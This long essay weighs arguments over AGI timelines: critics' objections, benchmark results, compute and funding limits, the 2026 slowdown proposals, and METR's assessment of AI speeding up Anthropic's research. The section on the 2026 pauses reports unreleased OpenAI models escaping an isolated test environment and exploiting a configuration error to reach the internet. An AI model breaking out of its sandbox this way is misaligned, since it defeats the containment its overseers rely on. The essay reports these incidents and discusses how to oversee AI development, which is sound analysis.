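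Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct itself, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it corrects nine in ten of its errors, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest where a system can't detect its errors, and weaker in programming, where it can run the code to check its work.

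Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed more practical problems in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that AI agents lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer properly, didn't handle enough kinds of input and had no continual learning, meaning they couldn't remember new information. He thought these problems were "tractable" but would take about ten years to solve, an estimate based on intuition from 15 years in the field.

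To explain the memory problem, Karpathy compared what a model learns in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in front of it to working memory. Patel calculated the difference for a version of Llama 3, one of Meta's models. The trained network can store only about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for every token it reads, about 35 million times as much. But the working memory is temporary. An assistant that spends a week learning how an office operates has to keep notes and reread them, because the network itself has not changed.

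Karpathy has since changed his view of agents greatly. By December 2025 he was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and by March he had almost stopped writing code by hand, according to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In May he joined Anthropic to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In October he wrote that about 5,000 people had access to systems in which thousands of agents could do years of expert work in weeks.

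He now has a stake in Anthropic's success, and the 5,000 is his own rough guess. Some of his earlier objections also remain. In the same post, quoted in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he says that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift" because models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. According to ilsoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte*, a model tries a problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that pass an automatic test. This works well for code and formal proofs, but not for negotiation or good advice, which no test can reliably mark.

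Demis Hassabis agrees with the critics about much of what today's systems lack. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide. Models could solve hard mathematical problems but still make elementary mistakes in logic or lose track of important details in a long conversation. Yet in October he brought his date for AGI forward, so he evidently expects researchers to solve these problems within about three years. He and LeCun disagree more about whether the present approach can solve them than about what the problems are.

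### Does money push everyone towards the same idea?

Some critics add that concentration makes a missing idea harder to find, because rich companies all pay for the same approach. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) explains that once a design is ahead, it can attract tools, training and hardware that make it more attractive still. Graphics chips developed for video games happened to suit deep learning. Its success then drew in money for bigger data centres, which favoured it even more. A company that explores an alternative pays the whole cost, but its rivals share the benefit if the alternative works.

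To test whether research was narrowing, they measured how varied the subjects were in AI papers from arXiv, a public research archive. They identified the subjects with a topic model, a program that infers what a paper is about from its words. Variety had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it specialised in methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

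*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. These figures show who can afford to test an idea at full scale, but they don't show that companies test fewer ideas than universities would with the same money.

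More recent evidence suggests that the narrowing continued. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks the subjects of papers at five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. At one conference, papers on large language models rose from almost none before 2022 to about 445 in 2025. Older subjects such as grammar correction lost much of their share as new researchers went into language models, but the number of papers on those subjects stayed roughly level.

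Word-based measures of variety can mislead. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much papers differ in their key phrases and at first found a sharp loss of variety in health and life sciences after 2022. Much of that loss disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because the papers had converged more in format than in subject. In computer science, by contrast, the study describes a field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

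The size of research teams may also matter. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work by how later works cited it. Suppose ten later papers cite a work, its sources, or both. If six cite only the work, two cite both, and two cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A high score means that the work displaced earlier ideas, and a negative score means that it developed them.

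Small teams scored higher on this measure. As team size rose from one to 50, papers fell by 70 percentiles, software by 50 and patents by 30. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it wasn't simply that unconventional people prefer small groups. The measure is biased, though, because a paper with a long list of sources gives later authors more chances to cite one of those sources.

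None of these studies settles what concentration does to AI now. Klinger and colleagues finished their study before the boom in language models, and public papers are weaker evidence about companies that now leave much of their work unpublished. The study also treats deep learning as one broad category, which hides some of the disagreement that matters most today. JEPA is a form of deep learning, so the field could converge on deep learning and still argue over LeCun's objection. And large companies can contain small teams, such as the eight researchers at Google who wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer.

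Concentration could even help find the missing idea. A company that owned the whole industry would keep all the benefit of a successful alternative, so it would have more reason to explore one than any one of five competing companies would. There is evidence that companies do less varied research than universities, but we can't infer from it whether a few companies do less varied research than many.

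### Tests built to expose the gaps

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar, an ability he thinks language models lack. In the first version, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Early language models did very badly. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%, at about 50 cents a puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

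The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of them. At release, the best AI model scored 0.5%, and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test set-up.

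Astra's two scores come from running the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, controls what stays in its working memory and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which the foundation uses for every developer's model. It scored higher in a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

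The foundation is right about how to compare models. But a company that wants an automated researcher can use whatever software it likes, so the 99.9% result is also relevant. It suggests that ordinary engineering can partly make up for a model's weak memory. A sceptic can fairly answer that people designed that memory system for the model. The games also test learning within a single game, so they don't show whether a system could build up experience over months in a job.

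The results support both sides in another way. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is evidence against the view that the ability was out of reach for language models. Yet Gemini's near-perfect score on the old puzzles was almost no help in predicting how its preview version would do on the new games. If scores start near zero again on each unfamiliar test, developers may be closing particular gaps without producing the general ability that Chollet had in mind.

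### Can rich companies pay for the alternatives?

A company can fund several methods at once. Suppose the main approach has a 50% chance of leading to AGI, and each of five neglected ones has an independent 10% chance. Funding all six raises the overall chance to about 70%. If the five alternatives take a quarter of the research effort and total effort triples every year, the main approach falls only about three months behind, because growth soon replaces the effort it gave up. The percentages are invented, but funding alternatives delays the main approach only slightly as long as budgets are growing this fast.

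Companies do some of this. Alongside Gemini, Google DeepMind has developed Genie, which Xataka describes as a departure from conventional language models. Meta funded LeCun's work on JEPA for years while it built language models. But *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun then left to build world models at his own start-up, AMI. A large company may fund an unfashionable idea without giving it enough computing power or attention to succeed.

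Investors can fund an approach after a company loses interest in it. Besides AMI, they have backed World Labs, which was founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and also builds models of physical space. These investments weaken the claim that capital is locked into language models, though a start-up may be unable to afford the compute to show how well its method works at large scale.

Commercial pressure can still determine which gaps developers fill first. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, another Chinese report on Karpathy's October post, gives his second reason for models' uneven abilities, which is that developers concentrate on profitable work such as business software and cybersecurity. If he is right, some abilities are missing partly because nobody has paid much for them, and money could buy those.

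The historical evidence doesn't clearly support either side. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy recalls that OpenAI's early Universe project tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents so rarely succeeded by chance that they had almost nothing to learn from, and extra computing power would mostly have been wasted. They needed a language model first. But language models needed enormous amounts of computing power, and Klinger and colleagues point out that many of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s but couldn't be put to use until suitable hardware existed. The next missing idea may likewise already be in print, but look unpromising because nobody has tried it at the necessary scale.

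### What would tell the two sides apart?

Continual learning is the most direct test. Someone could put a system into an unfamiliar job for six months and measure whether it makes fewer mistakes over time, keeps what it learned when the job changes, and forgets older skills. If successive models get steadily better at this as companies add compute and training, spending more money is working. If the results stay flat while compute rises a hundredfold, LeCun's side has the better explanation.

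The first scores on a new test, before developers have had time to train for it, would also be informative. If the best models started at 60% on a successor to ARC-AGI-3, that would be much stronger evidence of general learning than another rise from zero. So would large gains in work that no computer can grade, such as managing a difficult negotiation, if independent judges did the scoring.

Hassabis has proposed a more ambitious test, which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A pass would all but refute the claim that such systems only retrieve what they were trained on, as long as no later physics was in the training data. A failure would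 be much weaker evidence for that claim, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and hardly any human physicist could have done what Einstein did.

LeCun's company may provide the evidence. If a world model learned to handle unfamiliar objects with far less computing power than the best language models need, and the language models kept failing at the same tasks however much their developers spent, he would have shown that the idea mattered more than the budget. The large developers would presumably copy it, and the time they went without it would be a fair measure of how much the missing idea had delayed them.

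## What could stop the resources from growing?

A milestone that needs a thousand times today's compute is 4.3 years away if compute grows fivefold a year, and 7.5 years away if it grows 2.5-fold. Doubling the starting compute makes far less difference.

| Yearly growth in compute | Wait for a thousandfold increase | Time saved by starting with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | 5 months |
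| 4-fold | 5 years | 6 months |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 years | 9 months |
| 1.3-fold | 26 years | 2.6 years |

The bottom row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing and only chips improved, with computing power per dollar rising by the 30% a year that Berg and Ho assumed. Anyone who expects AGI soon because of compute must therefore also expect budgets to keep growing until it arrives.

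### Money

The AI industry's capital spending is nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it grew for four more years at 70% a year, the recent pace of the largest cloud companies, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of world output, allowing for some economic growth. Investors would fund that only if AI were already earning trillions of dollars. Without such revenue, spending growth has to slow by about 2030.

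A single fast-growing company could reach its limit sooner. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year, to almost $9 billion for the first half of 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass $1 trillion a year in 2029, more than the whole industry's capital spending today.

Anthropic can afford the next stage of this growth. Its share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That and the money it already held in June would cover nearly half of the roughly $450 billion in purchases and leases due by the end of 2030. Revenue would have to cover the rest, and in the first half of 2026 it was almost twice the compute bill.

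But those commitments average only about $100 billion a year, and a compute bill that kept quadrupling would reach almost $300 billion in 2028. Unless Anthropic signs much larger contracts, its plans imply slower growth from about 2028.

Investors could also lose confidence earlier. After the Democrats won the American midterm elections in November, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% in a day, Nvidia lost 9.3% and its rival AMD lost 17.3%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026). Investors feared stricter rules on data centres. Anthropic went public later that month. Its shares fell below their $83 offer price but had recovered to $106.45 by 30 November. Such swings matter most to companies that have to sell shares or borrow to pay for their next data centre.

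### Electricity and chips

To continue quadrupling its compute each year, OpenAI would have to keep roughly tripling its power supply annually, from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It would have to add about 11 gigawatts during 2027, more than the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that all American companies planned to install that year. Solar farms, batteries and foreign sites could supply some of the difference, but a shortage of electricity might still slow OpenAI's growth as early as 2027 or 2028.

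Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian operations of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that the capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. He saw more risk to later projects, which could face higher costs and slower approvals. His forecast is consistent with the arithmetic, because companies can keep releasing better models while their compute grows more slowly than before.

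Politicians could make the limit stricter. In June 2026, Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. The bill was still in committee after the midterms. Senator Bernie Sanders has since urged the new Democratic majority to pass a national moratorium, as Common Dreams reports.

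Chips are already scarce enough to raise prices. If the price of renting them kept rising by about 30% a year, as it did in 2026, it would cancel the yearly gain in computing power per dollar, and compute would grow no faster than spending. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in large quantities, so a memory shortage can leave a company without usable chips even if the processors are ready. New factories for processors or memory take years to build, so supply in 2027 and 2028 depends largely on decisions manufacturers have already made.

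The leading developers can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long either. If their resources only tripled each year, as the world's stock of AI compute did in 2025, a thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years instead of five.

### Training data

More compute is less useful without more data. To train a language model efficiently, developers usually increase both the model's size and the amount of its training text by the square root of the increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, the text must double each year. Starting from a typical model's 20 trillion tokens, developers would need 320 trillion after four years. They would probably have to repeat some text, add video, or train on material written by other models.

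In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a small example of what a data shortage might do. Meta trained three sizes of its Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the largest had little data for its size. Performance levelled off somewhat towards the largest size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this mismatch, the results lay closer to a straight line.

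A shortage of text would probably start to matter towards the end of the decade. It matters less in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate new problems that a computer can mark. Good examples may run out sooner for other work.

The best evidence that none of these limits is imminent comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck in training compute, experimental compute or data within the next 12 months. METR cautioned that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed something. The finding also covers only one, very well-funded company, and most of the limits calculated here would take effect after the 12-month period ends in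 November 2027.

### How much would slower growth delay AI?

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay using METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to Jones's equation, with experimental compute as the only research input, so hiring more researchers without buying more compute achieves nothing. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency soon grows λ/β times as fast. When training and experimental compute grow together, this gives:

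growth rate of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula predicts that the time horizon will double every 6.8 months, almost exactly the pace METR measured. If compute grows only twofold a year, the doubling takes 13.6 months.

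One projection of a slowdown uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, spending grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028, when compute is growing slowly.

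The delays could be even longer. The model assumes a constant γ, but Whitfill and colleagues saw weak signs that γ falls as compute rises. When they allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The forecast therefore depends heavily on γ, which they estimated from only two families of models.

A more serious problem is that AI can't speed up research in the model without extra compute, so the pace of progress can double only if compute growth speeds up too. METR estimated that by autumn 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Experimental compute might have grown faster, but METR's best guess was that AI itself had caused much of the speedup. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated are therefore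 a good guide only if AI's contribution fades or proves small.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down deliberately, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security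 concerns*.

Anthropic then announced a longer delay without an accident to prompt it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to meet a higher safety standard first. Dozens of engineers had moved from work on the models' abilities to work on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

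These pauses have a small effect on the date, partly because chips keep arriving while a training run is on hold. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, it has about 17% more after six weeks. If the company could use all of that for the delayed run, training that would have taken 90 days would take 77, and the run would finish about four weeks late instead of six. To move the date by years, companies would have to slow the growth of compute or leave much of it unused.

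### Support for a longer slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of buying time, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki later wrote that no company had made its models safe enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

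In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly and that progress would "still seem fast". Simple arithmetic on compute supports the second claim. If a milestone needs a thousand times today's compute, slowing yearly growth from 4-fold to 3.2-fold delays the milestone by a year, and slowing growth to 2.7-fold delays it by two. At either rate, companies would still more than double their compute every year.

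In July, the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay, holding back superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, so its proposal would require governments to restrain companies for more than a decade after AI could do much of the research itself.

Many ordinary researchers also favour slowing down, though the evidence is limited. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, another 15.7% wanted to pause it, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes the combined 54.9% who favoured slowing or pausing as more than half. But the poll had only 103 respondents. Even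 if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

An earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025) found that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured it. Opposing the fastest possible pace is a weaker position than wanting slower development than now, so we can't use the two surveys to measure how far opinion has moved.

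### Are a few companies easier to slow down?

Concentration could make restraint easier because fewer people have to agree. On 12 September, the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Hundreds of universities and start-ups probably couldn't do the same. Earlier in the year, the American government had blocked the release of powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds. Both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed its orders, as The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports.

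However, agreeing to a principle is much easier than giving up an advantage. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic's delay in November is some evidence against his view, but six weeks is a short delay for a company that had recently doubled its rate of progress.

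A leader that stops alone can also lose its lead. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so a longer pause might let competitors catch up. If the leaders agree to stop together, they may break competition law. Sam Altman has said any slowdown must not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs". OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the article on Anthropic's delay. A law that applied to every developer would solve both problems.

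Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes two options for such a law. It could limit how much compute companies can use to make AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train or release models above a certain level of ability without suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second, which targets dangerous abilities directly. But a regulator can count chips more easily than it can measure intelligence. OpenAI has suggested measuring it by how well a model predicts text, though Pachocki admits that companies calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

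He also proposes that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. This would allow only four to six major rounds of self-improvement a year, so companies could not legally keep shortening the rounds. They might still get around the rule by making many improvements that are each too small to count.

Someone would also have to check that companies had slowed down. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this, but only with enough access. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative before publication, partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. Evaluators could give such details to a regulator in confidence, which would be easier with five companies than with fifty.

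An agreement among the leading developers would still leave a lot of compute free for others. It may be better to enforce a limit through the hyperscalers, which own most of the chips. A law could require them to report or refuse very large training runs. Both they and chip makers would lose business. UA.News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

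AI developers themselves might gain financially from leaving the race. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that each more capable model costs far more than the last, so investors could see a clearer route to profit if companies dropped out. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors clearly didn't panic, though other factors may have contributed to the rise.

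### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown, repeating that "whoever wins AI, wins". The midterms made restrictions more likely, but Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. With Trump opposed, the bill has little chance of becoming law before 2029 unless many Republicans support it.

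Trump's main argument is that China would win if American companies slowed down. China's government has shown little interest in slowing down with them. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the government dismissed Amodei's proposal in September as a "Cold War tactic". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. One expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a deal could be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

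But America may not need a deal to keep its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

If American companies gave up half their compute, they would fall back by about six months at fourfold yearly growth, which is nearly all of their current lead over China. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute to erase much of America's lead but probably not all of it, because China is short of chips and would lose some of the help it gets from American progress. Waiting longer to release finished models to the public would protect the lead better, since Chinese developers would have to wait to learn from them. But it would do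 little to delay the singularity, because American companies could still use those models for their own research.

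## Is AI's work on AI now adding more speed than money does?

A developer that delays releasing its best models can still use them to build the next ones, and by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was doing so on a large scale. METR's central estimates imply that roughly 40% of the company's rate of progress came from AI's help, and about half from the growth in chips, staff and ideas that had driven progress before. These shares don't fully separate AI's contribution from money's, because the AI systems doing the research run on chips that somebody has to buy.

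### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of the report's summary. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but that they give it free use of their models.

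Anthropic gave METR the test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and its spending on AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the full list and adds that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff gave a wider range after considering all the evidence, and would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A wider range makes sense because the confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for doubt about whether they measure the right thing.

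The estimate also depends on where the faster trend begins. Anthropic did a similar calculation for Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from about 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it came one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4, more than four times the old rate. METR had more models, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October. The newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people with access only to public models will see less acceleration.

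METR lists reasons it may have overstated the speed-up. The index consists mostly of well-specified tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

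Whether the true figure is slightly above or below two matters to Anthropic because of its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

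In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. In its share-offering prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

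### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. METR considered this figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

The 80% refers to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the added 1, or 40% of the total. In METR's wider range, AI's share of the total would be 18% if the true pace is 1.3 and 53% if it is 3. So AI probably adds somewhat less speed than all the earlier drivers of progress combined, but if the true pace is 3, it adds 60% more than they did.

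AI's help looks much larger when we compare it with extra money. If AI kept progress at twice the old pace, a milestone that had been three years away would arrive 18 months sooner. With research effort already tripling every year, a company would need six to eleven times its researchers and compute to save as much time. No developer could buy that much extra capacity at once.

Anthropic's staff report an even larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. They had reported about half that a few months earlier, when using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, so these figures are weak evidence of the effect's size, though better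 evidence that it grew.

A measurement of output gives a lower figure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. As an illustration, if coding and other research work matter equally and each can partly replace the other (σ = 1), eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If AI also writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code increases only fourfold and output doubles. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

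The AI systems mostly act as assistants. METR found that they could not yet, on their own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, though it saw signs that independent work would soon play a larger role.

### Did Anthropic just catch up with OpenAI?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer offers another explanation for the faster pace. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a problem. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the change. Anthropic's models show no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

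Nostalgebraist adds that if reasoning models had doubled the pace of improvement in 2024 and AI's work on AI had doubled it again in 2025, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did originally, but they are not. Each company's pace has doubled once, and Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI because it was already improving slightly faster before its pace doubled.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. In April, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were the main cause. But the analysis doesn't show what drove Anthropic's progress over the following six months.

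METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but its argument is about why the faster pace has continued. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

That argument does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, even though AI agents had not started it. A new kind of training can keep producing gains for years if a company keeps expanding and refining it. METR may have a better answer in the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but the published evidence does not establish a figure as high as 80%.

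A second clear acceleration at Anthropic would help settle the question, because the switch to reasoning models can explain one doubling of the pace but is unlikely to explain another. It would also help to know whether a team's progress slows when it temporarily gives up its best AI tools. A company running this experiment would lose some time but wouldn't have to publish any secrets.

In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can yet judge whether 80% is too high, so that figure deserves less confidence than the measured rise in scores.

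### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold. She first separates algorithms from training compute. Both make models more capable, but AI's help with research improves only the algorithms. If the two had contributed equally, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

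Her second step treats labour and experimental compute as separate inputs. She assumes that they matter equally and that σ is 1, so research effort is the square root of their product. Tripling the effort without extra compute then requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times.

This step depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily researchers' labour can replace experiments. If σ is 2, about six times the labour triples research effort, but if σ is 0.5, extra labour can at most double it. METR's finding is therefore evidence against a very low σ, provided that AI caused most of the acceleration. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AI might also help researchers learn more from each experiment.

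In her third step, Cotra accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI must provide more and more help just to keep progress at its new pace. This raises her estimate from between four and nine to about ten. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would achieve less, because the team would have to divide the work and coordinate.

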